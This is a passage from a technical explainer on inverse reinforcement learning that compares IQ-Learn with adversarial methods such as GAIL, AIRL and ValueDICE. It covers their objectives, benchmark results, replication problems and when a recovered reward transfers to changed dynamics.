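| Bounded: between −R_max and R_max | x | 2R_max × total variation | R_max where the learner visits less often than the expert, −R_max where it visits more often |
| Smooth: changes by at most K per unit of distance | x | K × Wasserstein-1 | No formula |
| Squared penalty r²/4α | x − x²/4α | α × χ²(ρ_π‖ρ_E) | 2α(1 − ρ_π/ρ_E) |
| Other penalty | log(2 − e^(−x)) | 2 × Jensen–Shannon | log ½(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π) |
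| Other penalty | 1 − e^(−x) | KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) | log(ρ_E/ρ_π) |

The squared penalty is the easiest to implement, because it adds one term to the loss. For total variation, Garg and colleagues limit the size of Q to (R_max + log|A|)/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. Any Q-function whose rewards are bounded by R_max obeys this limit, but a Q-function within the limit can imply much larger rewards. With R_max = ½, four actions and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 189, which allows a reward of more than 300 for a single step. For Wasserstein-1, they penalise large gradients. This penalty was hard to stabilise in complex environments, so their online experiments use only χ².

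They also compared divergences on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, using one expert trajectory and ten random seeds. Jensen–Shannon, χ² and squared Hellinger performed similarly. The standard form of KL, φ(x) = −e^(−(x+1)), did worse. Their modified form of KL, the one in the table, did noticeably better than the standard form.

The two forms minimise the same divergence, and their best rewards differ only by a constant. When the learner matches the expert, the standard form implies a reward of −1 at every step and the modified form implies 0. Garg and colleagues suspect a problem with the set of optimal Q-functions that the standard form produces, but they don't say what it is. One plausible cause is that a constant reward of −1 favours policies that end the episode early. The least-squares repair addresses IQ-Learn's wider problems at episode ends.

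### The algorithm

Garg and colleagues say that IQ-Learn adds about 15 lines of code to an existing reinforcement-learning method. That method is soft Q-learning with a neural network for discrete actions and soft actor-critic for continuous actions. Soft actor-critic trains a Q-network (the critic) and a policy network (the actor).

```
Given: expert transitions (s, a, s'), a Q-network, an empty replay buffer
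       (continuous actions only: a policy network π)

Repeat:
    Act with the current policy; add the transitions to the buffer
    Draw a batch: half expert transitions, half from the buffer

    Compute V for every s and s' in the batch:
        discrete:    V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)
        continuous:  V(s) = Q(s,ã) − log π(ã|s), with ã drawn from π

    reward_term = average of φ(Q(s,a) − γV(s')) over the expert half
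    value_term  = average of V(s) − γV(s') over the whole batch
    Change Q by a gradient step that raises reward_term − value_term

    Continuous only: change π by a gradient step that raises
        the average of Q(s,ã) − log π(ã|s)
```

The value term replaces (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]. Estimating the start-state value directly would be simple, but the update would lower V only at the start states, and Garg and colleagues found that the network overfits to them. The telescoping identity lets the algorithm estimate the same quantity from all visited states. The identity holds for any policy's visits, so the algorithm can also use transitions from earlier policies. The offline form uses only the expert's transitions for this term.

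The replacement is exact only if the batch weights later steps by γᵗ, and a replay buffer normally draws all steps equally often. For an episode of T steps, the plain sum of V(s) − γV(s') equals

V(s₀) + (1 − γ)[V(s₁) + … + V(s_{T−1})] − γV(s_T)

With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the intermediate states have a total of about ten times the weight of the start state. The practical algorithm therefore holds down the value of all the states that the learner and the expert visit. The last state's weight has the opposite sign, so it matters how an implementation values the end of an episode.

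Random transitions create another gap between theory and practice, because the objective applies φ to the expected reward but each recorded step supplies only one next state. For a squared penalty, the average of (Q − γV(s'))² over next states equals the square of the expected reward plus γ² times the variance of V(s'). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* derives this identity for Bellman errors in general. In the version of the two-state example where going fails one time in ten, the reward for going is 1.241 and its square is 1.54, but the sampled squares average 1.73. Sampling therefore adds a penalty for actions with uncertain outcomes, which vanishes in deterministic environments.

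The squared penalty (Q(s,a) − γV(s'))² is also the loss that soft Q-learning would use if every reward were zero, so reducing it pulls Q(s,a) towards the discounted value of the next state. In their online experiments, Garg and colleagues found that training was more stable when they applied the penalty to the learner's transitions as well as the expert's. The penalty can then pass value back from states the expert visited to states that lead to them. *LS-IQ*, a 2023 follow-up, analyses how this penalty affects the implicit reward.

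A small test by Garg and colleagues shows the benefit of using the environment's dynamics. In a 100-step task, the first action leads to a good state half the time and to a bad state the other half, and one action in the bad state leads back to the good one. The single expert trajectory never enters the bad state, so behavioural cloning has no data there, and it scored about 54 points out of 100. Online IQ-Learn scored 100, as did SQIL, a simpler method that gives a reward of 1 to expert transitions and 0 to the learner's own.

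The continuous version still alternates between updating two networks, as adversarial training does, but its policy network has a known target, π_Q, which depends only on the current Q. Garg and colleagues kept the default settings of the underlying methods, except that they changed the entropy weight and, in complex environments, lowered the policy's learning rate. They found that target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the Q-network, helped with continuous control. On the Atari games, target networks made a noticeable difference only in Space Invaders.

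### Reading out the policy and the reward

After training, the policy is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) for discrete actions and the policy network for continuous ones. The reward for a transition from s to s' is Q(s,a) − γV(s'), so scoring an unrecorded action requires finding the next state, either by trying the action in the environment or by using a model of the dynamics. Garg and colleagues list this dependence on dynamics as a limitation and suggest training a separate reward network on the computed values to make the reward explicit.

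They also describe a variant whose reward depends only on the state. It takes the expert's states but replaces the expert's actions with actions from the current policy:

E over expert states and the learner's actions of φ(Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')]) − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The algorithm treats the action probabilities in the first term as fixed when it computes the gradient. For a fixed policy, the best reward in a state is then the same for every action, because the objective distinguishes between actions only through the learner's own choice. Garg and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version that solves each maximisation completely before updating the policy, no round makes the result worse, measured as the divergence between the learner's and the expert's state frequencies minus the learner's entropy.

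The variant can learn from recordings that show only the expert's states. But its next states have to come from the learner's own actions, and Garg and colleagues tested it online. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it reached an average return of 2,507 from one demonstration and 3,465 from ten, against about 3,530 for the expert. On LunarLander it averaged 20 from one demonstration and 220 from ten, and results varied widely between runs.

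## How it differs from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

IQ-Learn and the adversarial methods start from the same game between a reward and a policy. IQ-Learn represents both with one Q-function, while adversarial methods train the two against each other, with a classifier supplying the reward. The best-known adversarial methods are generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which produces only a policy, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which also produces a reward.

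### GAIL: rewards from a classifier

Ho and Ermon took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy generates behaviour, and a network called the discriminator estimates D(s,a), the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the learner. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, which changes nothing.) The game is

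min_π max_D  E_E[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

where λ is the entropy weight. In each round, the learner acts in the environment, and the discriminator takes a gradient step towards separating the new pairs from the expert's. The policy then takes a reinforcement-learning step with −log(1 − D(s,a)) as its reward. Ho and Ermon used a method that limits how far each step can move the policy, because the gradient estimates are noisy.

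For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

The optimal discriminator's odds, D/(1 − D), equal the density ratio ρ_E/ρ_π, which is how many times more often the expert visits a state-action pair than the learner does. With this discriminator, the first two terms of the objective sum to twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, minus log 4. The policy's reward is log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π), which is log 2 more than the best reward in IQ-Learn's Jensen–Shannon version. The two methods therefore have the same optimal policy if they use the same entropy weight and episodes never end.

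On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, it matched the expert at every dataset size Ho and Ermon tried, while behavioural cloning never got past 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on Reacher, a simple arm task. GAIL's main weakness was that it needed about as many steps in the environment as ordinary reinforcement learning took to train the experts from the true reward.

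GAIL also does not recover a usable reward. Once the learner matches the expert, the optimal discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so every action gets the same reward.

### AIRL: a reward inside the discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by fixing the form of the discriminator:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

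The formula takes π(a|s) directly from the current policy, so training the discriminator changes only f. An earlier proposal applied the same form to whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, the discriminator overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor signal, so AIRL applies the form to single steps.

```
Given: expert transitions (s, a, s'), a policy π, a discriminator containing f

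Repeat:
    Run π in the environment and record its transitions
    Train f so that D separates the expert's transitions from π's
    Set the reward to log D − log(1 − D)
    Improve π on that reward with any reinforcement-learning method
```

The reward in the third step simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Its sum over an episode is the total of f plus the entropy bonus, so the policy step is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

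The best discriminator shows what f converges to. Its odds are exp(f)/π and must equal the density ratio, which gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s) )

where ρ(s) is the frequency of the state, summed over actions. The second term is a bonus for states that the learner visits too rarely, and it vanishes when the learner matches the expert. That leaves log π_E(a|s), which for a soft-optimal expert equals Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage of the action.

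In the lorry example, suppose the expert stays back 80% of the time and the learner gets stuck behind lorries as often as the expert does. The table gives the rewards for staying back and for overtaking, assuming each method has found its best reward against the learner in question.

| Reward for staying back / overtaking | Learner does each half the time | Learner matches the expert |
|---|---|---|
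| GAIL | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| AIRL, reward given to the policy | 0.47 / −0.92 | 0 / 0 |
| AIRL, f | −0.22 / −1.61 | −0.22 / −1.61 |
| IQ-Learn, χ² penalty with α = 1 | 0.75 / −3 | 0 / 0 |

AIRL's learned function f would still carry information about the reward if the learner matched the expert exactly, because AIRL's formula accounts for log π separately. IQ-Learn's optimal reward, like GAIL's, is a function of the density ratio between the learner and the expert, so an exact match would make it constant. It keeps some information only because the entropy bonus stops the learner from matching the expert exactly.

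The advantage is still an awkward reward, since it just scores each action by how strongly the expert prefers it in the original environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks, a reward g and a shaping term h that depends only on the state:

f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + γh(s') − h(s)

Setting f to log π_E and solving for g gives

g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + h(s) − γh(s')

This is the inverse soft Bellman operator with h in place of V. In the two-state example, h(s1) = 1.609 gives g = 1.386 for going and −1.448 for staying, the same rewards that the simplest Q-function gives. Other values of h(s1) give the other rows of the earlier table.

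IQ-Learn chooses among these rewards with its penalty. AIRL can instead restrict g to depend on the state alone, which aims to produce a reward that still works when the environment changes. Under this restriction, with the value of s2 fixed at 0, the example has only one solution, h(s1) = −1.540 and g(s1) = −1.763, so every step spent in s1 earns a negative reward. Fu and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the optimal g is that reward and the optimal h is the soft value, each up to a constant.

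On ordinary imitation tasks, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL while also learning a reward. With 50 demonstrations and no restriction on g, it scored 1,239 on Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, against 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, it scored 1,840 against 1,643 for GAIL and 1,811 for the expert.

### ValueDICE: a Q-function with an opponent

GAIL and AIRL need new behaviour samples after every policy update, because the density ratio compares the expert with the current policy. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC, 2018) is a variant of GAIL that reuses old samples. Its discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of past policies instead of the current one, which changes the problem being solved.

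Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, removed the need for fresh behaviour with algebra. Their method, ValueDICE, starts from a formula for the KL divergence as a maximum over functions x:

KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = max_x  E_π[x] − log E_E[exp x]

The best x is log(ρ_π/ρ_E) plus a constant, so −x acts as the reward. They then substitute

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s',a')]

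with a' drawn from the policy. The average of x over the learner's behaviour telescopes to the start states, just as in IQ-Learn, and the game becomes

max_π min_ν  log E_E[ exp( ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s',a')] ) ] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

−ν is a Q-function, and the substitution is the inverse Bellman operator without an entropy bonus. ValueDICE therefore has no reward network and no separate reinforcement-learning algorithm, but it still trains a policy network π adversarially against ν, alternating between gradient steps that update ν to lower the objective and steps that update π to raise it.

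*SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) lists three problems with ValueDICE. Its objective takes the logarithm of an average over expert data, so gradients from small batches are biased. When demonstrations are scarce, it mixes replay data into the objective, which changes the problem it solves. Its change of variables also relies on an assumption that rarely holds in training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested ValueDICE on Half-Cheetah with demonstrations from policies trained by different algorithms. Performance depended on which algorithm had trained the expert, and ValueDICE sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy. Both papers propose replacements for ValueDICE.

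The bias may be the least important of these problems. Kostrikov and colleagues found that reducing it made a negligible difference, and Garg and colleagues found that the biased form of KL did about as well as their unbiased form in a LunarLander test.

Garg and colleagues also object to the adversarial policy step, but their argument depends on φ decreasing somewhere, as it does for the χ² divergence. ValueDICE's exponential φ increases everywhere, so in the tabular case its policy step raises the value of the policy's own actions, like a soft actor-critic step without the entropy bonus. The objection applies better to an adversarial version of χ² IQ-Learn than to ValueDICE.

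### AIRL and IQ-Learn side by side

| | AIRL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | Reward g, shaping term h and a policy, plus any value network that the reinforcement-learning method uses | Q-network; with continuous actions, also a policy |
| Order of updates | Act, train the discriminator, train the policy, repeat | Discrete actions: only Q. Continuous actions: Q, then the policy, repeat |
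| Where the reward is | In g, which gives a value for any state-action pair | In Q, as Q(s,a) − γV(s'), so computing it requires the next state |
| Data | Expert transitions, and fresh runs of the current policy in every round | Expert transitions and, in the online version, the learner's own past and present runs |
| Guarantees | At the optimum of the game, the policy equals the expert's and f equals log π_E. Fu and colleagues don't prove that alternating updates get there | For a table of Q-values with exact expectations, any point with zero gradient is a global optimum. The policy there is close to the expert's but may not equal it. The proof doesn't cover neural networks |

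### How far "non-adversarial" holds

Garg and colleagues describe IQ-Learn's training as non-adversarial and attribute its stability to this, but the underlying problem is still a game. They prove that J(π,Q) has a single saddle point, which corresponds to the saddle point of the original game over rewards and policies. Maximising J* still involves the policy, because J*(Q) is the minimum of J over policies.

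Any max-min problem can be rewritten as a single optimisation by substituting the inner player's best answer. GAIL, for example, can be described as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence over policies, without a discriminator. But GAIL's inner answer depends on the density ratio, which can't be computed from the policy network alone, so GAIL has to train a classifier to estimate it. IQ-Learn's inner answer is the policy exp(Q − V), which for an Atari game takes a sum over at most 18 actions to compute. IQ-Learn therefore still has an inner player, but doesn't need to search for its answer.

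Without a reward penalty, IQ-Learn maximises the expert's average of Q(s,a) − V(s). Its gradient pushes Q up by 1 for the expert's action and down by π_Q(a|s) for every action. If the driver's Q-values are 2 for staying back and 1 for overtaking, the downward push is 0.73 on staying back and 0.27 on overtaking. An adversarial method would make the same update if its policy were always up to date.

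This exactness requires discrete actions. Text meets this requirement because each next token comes from a finite list, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) lists several adaptations of Q-learning and inverse reinforcement learning ideas to language models. With continuous actions, IQ-Learn uses a policy network, and any lag in that network affects the rewards. The coin-tossing driver's value was 0.120 too low, so with γ = 0.99, a Q-update that relied on this policy would overstate the reward for the step leading to the lorry by 0.119.

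The continuous version also alternates between a Q-step that raises J and a policy step that lowers it wherever φ is rising, which is adversarial training by the usual definition. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) makes the same point and argues that this causes instability similar to GAIL's. Its evidence is from IQ-MPC, which combines IQ-Learn's objective with a learned model of the environment. In some tasks the critic overpowered the policy, and in others IQ-MPC failed to hold expert-level performance during long training runs. This is only indirect evidence about IQ-Learn, because the paper proposes a competing method and a learned environment model can cause problems of its own.

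Adversarial training is simpler in continuous IQ-Learn than in GAIL. An actor-critic version of GAIL trains a discriminator, a critic that has to track the discriminator's changing rewards, and a policy. IQ-Learn merges the discriminator and the critic, and its policy has a known target. I'd call the discrete version non-adversarial in practice and the continuous version less adversarial than GAIL. Training can still be unstable in both versions, because a neural Q-function can be unstable even without an adversary.

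### The 2021 benchmark

Garg and colleagues did not include AIRL when they compared methods on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each method learned from a single expert trajectory per task, drawn from a pool of 30 produced by an expert trained with soft actor-critic. All methods used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the scores are averages over several random seeds. The comparison used a standard library's implementation of GAIL and the official code for ValueDICE.

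| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,252.5 | 3,305.1 | 3,312.1 | 3,546.4 | 3,532.7 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080.0 | 4,080.6 | 3,835.6 | 5,076.6 | 5,098.3 |
| Walker | 4,013.7 | 4,107.9 | 3,842.6 | 5,134.0 | 5,274.5 |
| Ant | 2,299.1 | 1,437.5 | 1,806.3 | 4,362.9 | 4,700.0 |
| Humanoid | 232.6 | 380.5 | 644.5 | 5,227.1 | 5,312.8 |

With one demonstration trajectory, all four methods came close to the expert on Hopper. On Humanoid, IQ-Learn nearly matched the expert, while GAIL scored 232.6 and a random policy scores about 123. With ten trajectories, GAIL improved only to 372, while ValueDICE reached 2,001, behavioural cloning 2,057 and IQ-Learn 5,288.

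GAIL's score of 232.6 is hard to reconcile with Ho and Ermon's result that GAIL matched the expert on the same kind of task. The two teams used different implementations of GAIL and trained their experts with different algorithms. The score probably reflects one implementation in one setting, so I wouldn't treat it as the best GAIL can do.

On Atari games, IQ-Learn learned from images and 20 demonstrations:

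| Game | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 21 |
| Breakout | 320 | 376 |
| Space Invaders | 807 | 823 |
| BeamRider | 3,025 | 4,295 |
| Seaquest | 2,349 | 2,393 |
| Q*bert | 12,940 | 11,496 |

On Atari games, IQ-Learn converged in about 300,000 steps. Its normalised scores were three to seven times those of earlier methods such as SQIL, while GAIL and ValueDICE still scored close to random after a million steps. The "non-adversarial" description fits best here because these games have discrete actions.

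### What later comparisons found

Other groups have often got much worse results from IQ-Learn. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues ran the official IQ-Learn code on four MuJoCo tasks in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025). In the table, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the expert. DAIL is their own adversarial method.

| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
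|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| IQ-Learn | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| DAIL | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.72 | 0.97 |

IQ-Learn did worse than cloning on three tasks and matched it on the fourth. Chirra and colleagues used sparser demonstrations than the 2021 experiments did, keeping every 20th transition from ten trajectories of 1,000 steps, or about 500 transitions in total. Sparse data can't be the whole explanation, because DAIL came close to the expert or beat it with the same amount. Scores at or below random suggest that the set-up didn't suit IQ-Learn, and Chirra and colleagues give no details of how they tuned it. They do cite two 2024 studies that found the same pattern.

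Two more papers report problems with IQ-Learn. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) found that it performed poorly when given 10% of a demonstration lasting one life in an Atari game, far less data than the 20 demonstrations in the original test. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) compared IQ-Learn with GAIL, cloning and another inverse reinforcement learning method, using open-source implementations. It describes IQ-Learn's training as unstable, possibly because of errors in approximating the soft Q-function.

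Like the 2021 paper, each of these papers promotes its own method, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Even allowing for that, IQ-Learn's near-expert scores in one lab and near-random scores in another, partly with the same code, suggest that it is sensitive to its settings and data. The 2021 table shows how well IQ-Learn can perform when its inventors run it, but it is weak evidence that removing the discriminator makes training reliable.

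Adversarial methods have also come to need less interaction with the environment. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) adds a learned model of the environment and reaches its best performance on Humanoid after about 90,000 steps, compared with about 220,000 for OPT-AIL, a recent adversarial method without such a model. However, the experiments used 64 expert trajectories and did not include IQ-Learn.

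### Where adversarial methods have the advantage

An adversarial method computes its reward as a separate step, and researchers can change that step. DAIL is an example. Chirra and colleagues left the discriminator alone and searched for a better way to turn its estimate of the density ratio into a reward. A language model proposed 200 candidate formulas, and the best one, with x for the logarithm of the density ratio, was

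r = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In the lorry example with the coin-tossing learner, this gives 0.44 for staying back and 0.04 for overtaking. GAIL gives 0.34 for overtaking, so it still pays a good deal for behaviour that the expert mostly avoids. AIRL's −0.92 has a different drawback. In games where an episode can end early, mostly negative rewards encourage the learner to end it, and Chirra and colleagues suggest this is why AIRL did poorly on a set of small Atari-like games. DAIL beat GAIL and AIRL on most of their tests, but its formula doesn't correspond to any divergence, so it has no theoretical guarantee.

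A separate reward also makes it easy to add other terms, such as a penalty for using too much energy. IQ-Learn computes the reward from Q, so adding a term requires changing the objective or training a new policy afterwards.

Adversarial methods adapt easily to demonstrations without recorded actions, such as video. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) trains a discriminator on states alone, and *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (2022) describes a version of GAIL whose discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) learns from a single trajectory of states after pre-training on 10,000 state pairs from random behaviour. IQ-Learn's state-only variant needed ten demonstrations to come close to the expert on Hopper.

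This flexibility has made adversarial imitation popular in computer animation and robotics. In adversarial motion priors, a discriminator learns from motion-capture clips what natural movement looks like, and its output serves as a reward alongside a task reward, such as one for walking towards a target. The clips don't need to show the task. Researchers have used the technique for simulated characters and real four-legged robots.

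The approach can still fail badly on hardware. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on the tabletop game Klask, includes GAIL as a baseline meant to expose weaknesses. The trained policy commanded its maximum speed on 99.65% of steps. That maximum was five times the highest speed in the data used to build the benchmark's motor model, so the policy's simulated behaviour is weak evidence of what a real robot would do.

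Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a long series of refinements meant to make GAIL more stable, but none removes the assumption, shared with inverse Q-learning, that the demonstrations come from experts. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that GAIL and AIRL both make this assumption and can't handle recordings from people of widely varying skill. IQ-Learn, as Garg and colleagues formulated it, has the same limitation because its objective treats every recorded action as worth copying.

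## What the recovered reward means and when it transfers

Rewards that explain the same demonstrations are interchangeable for copying the demonstrator in the same environment, but not for reuse after a change, such as a closed road, a new motor in a robot or a new chip design.

### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Take any function f that assigns a number to each state, and add f(s) − γf(s') to the reward for every transition from s to s'. This is called reward shaping. Over an episode, the additions come to

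f(s₀) − γf(s₁) + γf(s₁) − γ²f(s₂) + γ²f(s₂) − … = f(s₀)

Potential-based shaping changes every policy's total reward from a given start state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Their theorem covers agents without an entropy bonus, but shaping doesn't change the bonus, so soft-optimal policies stay the same too.

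The one free number per state in the two-state example comes from shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that shaping is the only ambiguity left by a soft-optimal policy in a single environment. The rewards that explain the policy are exactly those of the form log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')], where v(s) can be any number for each state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also undetermined in situations that no soft-optimal agent would reach from the start states.

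Setting v to zero everywhere gives r = log π(a|s). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this reward myopic because an agent maximizing it can ignore the future. Behavioural cloning estimates log π, so it also produces a reward that explains the demonstrations. A recovered reward is more informative than a cloned policy only if something narrows the choice of reward, such as an assumption about what the reward depends on or data from a second environment.

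### Swapping the buttons

In the two-state example, button A moves the agent from s1 to s2, and button B keeps it in s1. The expert presses A 80% of the time. The simplest Q-function implied a reward of 1.386 for pressing A, −1.448 for pressing B and 0 in s2. We call this reward function the button reward.

A state-only reward of 0 for every step in s1 and 1.763 for every step in s2, whatever the agent presses, explains the expert just as well. The soft value of s2 is then 1.763/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 17.635, and that of s1 is 16.094. In s1, the value of pressing A is 0.9 × 17.635 = 15.871 and the value of pressing B is 0.9 × 16.094 = 14.485. The difference is log 4, so the agent presses A 80% of the time, as the expert does.

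Now suppose an engineer rewires the buttons so that A keeps the agent in s1 and B leads to s2. The table shows how often a soft-optimal agent leaves s1 at each step under four rewards, including the one IQ-Learn recovers with a χ² penalty and α = 1.

| Reward | Before rewiring | After rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| State-only: 0 in s1, 1.763 in s2 | 80% | 80% |
| Button reward: A 1.386, B −1.448 | 80% | 0.00002% |
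| Shifted button reward: A 0, B −1.587 | 80% | 8% |
| IQ-Learn's optimum: A 0.03, B −1.20 | 71% | 9% |

With the state-only reward, the agent switches to button B and leaves as readily as before. With the button reward, pressing A now gives a reward of 1.386 at every step, for a discounted total of about 13.9 if the agent keeps pressing it. Pressing B gives a reward of −1.448 and leads to a state with no reward, so the agent has about a one in 4.5 million chance of leaving at each step.

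This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem, because shaping attaches the extra reward to the move from s to s', not to the button. Shaping the state-only reward with the right f gives a reward of 1.386 for moving from s1 to s2 and −1.448 for staying in s1. The button reward has the same values, but an agent that receives them for its moves still leaves s1 80% of the time after the rewiring. In the original environment, pressing A and moving to s2 always happened together, so no recording could show which of the two the expert valued.

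IQ-Learn's formula for the reward of a transition, Q(s,a) − γV(s'), depends on both the button and the next state, so one could also recompute the reward after the rewiring. Pressing A would then give a reward of 1.386 − 0.9 × 1.609 = −0.062, and pressing B would give 0. The soft-optimal policy for these rewards still presses A 80% of the time, which now means leaving s1 only 20% of the time. Recomputing the reward this way makes the agent repeat the expert's old button presses in any environment, because Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the recomputed reward whatever the next states are.

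So IQ-Learn rewards fail after the rewiring, whether we keep the old ones or recompute them. Garg and colleagues list this dependence on the dynamics as a limitation, and it means their rewards can't simply be reused in an environment with different dynamics.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

AIRL's state-only restriction can avoid the problem. To prove that it recovers the true reward, Fu and colleagues also assume a condition on how the states connect, which they call decomposability. Cao and colleagues found that the condition's wording leaves the role of actions unclear, and that on some readings the condition is too weak.

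In their version, two states are linked if some single state can lead to either of them, depending on the action, or if a chain of such links connects them. In a deterministic environment, the demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. The two-state example meets this condition because s1 can lead to s1 or to s2.

Recovery fails, for example, when a bridge is the only way onto an island, every crossing ends on the island, and drivers always leave on the next step. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward for the bridge and subtracting 1 from the reward for the island changes no decision, so we can't tell from the recordings whether drivers like the bridge or the island. When transitions are random, the environment must also offer enough actions with different effects. If there is only one action, the agent makes no choices, and an observer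 learns nothing about its reward.

A state-only reward may also not exist. If the example had a third button C that, like B, keeps the agent in s1, then B and C would be equally good under any state-only reward, and the expert should press them equally often. If the expert instead presses B 15% of the time and C 5%, no state-only reward fits. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the values v(s) by least squares, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

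Even a good fit doesn't prove that the expert cared only about states. An expert who simply likes pressing button A would produce the same recordings in the original environment, but would keep pressing it after the rewiring.

Fu and colleagues tested the restriction by learning a reward in one environment and then training a new policy on it in a changed one. In one test, they moved the wall of a maze so that the agent had to go round the other side. In the other, they disabled two legs of the four-legged Ant, so it had to move differently. With a state-only reward, AIRL did about as well in the maze as training on the true reward. It also got the damaged Ant moving forwards, though it fell well short of training on the true reward there. With a reward that could depend on actions, AIRL failed both tests. Fu and colleagues report that AIRL greatly outperformed earlier methods in these settings.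 *oIRL* (2020) builds on AIRL to learn rewards of this kind together with a policy over skills that last several steps.

IQ-Learn's state-only variant is meant to recover the same kind of reward. Garg and colleagues plotted the reward it recovered on a task where a point has to reach a target behind a barrier. The reward was high on all sides of the target, so it didn't depend on the direction of movement. They did not reuse this reward in an environment with different dynamics.

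### Watching the expert under different conditions

More varied demonstrations can remove the need to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two soft-optimal agents determine their shared reward up to a constant if the agents act under sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors. The environments are sufficiently different if two value functions, one for each environment, can produce the same shaping term v(s) − γ E[v(s')] for every state and action only when at least one of them is constant.

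The original and rewired buttons pass this test. Let v and w be the soft values of s1 before and after the rewiring, and set the value of s2 to 0. If the expert switches buttons and keeps leaving s1 80% of the time, the two rewards must satisfy

r(A) = log 0.8 + v = log 0.2 + 0.1w

r(B) = log 0.2 + 0.1v = log 0.8 + w

The only solution is v = w = −1.540, with both rewards equal to −1.763. Being in s1 is therefore 1.763 worse per step than being in s2, whichever button the expert presses. If the expert instead keeps pressing A 80% of the time, the same method gives v = w = 0, and pressing A is worth 1.386 more than pressing B, whichever state it leads to.

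Two environments that differ only slightly are enough to identify the reward in theory, but not in practice. Suppose the second environment is the same as the first, except that A fails one time in ten. An expert with the state-only reward would press A 79.7% of the time there, and an expert with the button reward 80.3%. An observer would need tens of thousands of presses to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues point out that, in general, the recovered reward is stable only if the equations for the two value functions are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies don't become large errors in the reward.

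A known episode end can also reveal the reward, because the expert's choice on the last step depends only on immediate rewards. An expert with the state-only reward would press each button half the time on that step, and one with the button reward would press A 94% of the time. Cao and colleagues show when a known end is enough to determine a reward that doesn't change over time. In a deterministic environment, it is enough if the start state can lead back to itself in one step and the episode is long enough to reach every state.

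Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and estimate the weights from n expert trajectories. They prove that the squared error of the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a hundred times as many trajectories make the weights about ten times as accurate. The error measure excludes changes in the reward that leave behaviour the same. In deterministic environments where some reward in the class explains the expert, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

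Fitting a policy directly, known as behavioral cloning, achieves a similar rate to inverse reinforcement learning when the expert's policy has a simple form in the features. Inverse reinforcement learning has the advantage when a few features describe what the expert wants but the resulting policy is complicated, while cloning has it when the policy is simple and no reward in the chosen class leads to it.

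### What the χ² penalty selects

Standard IQ-Learn uses neither a state-only restriction nor a second environment, so its penalty determines which reward it recovers. With the χ² penalty and α = 1, the reward would be zero if the learner matched the expert exactly, and only the entropy bonus prevents that.

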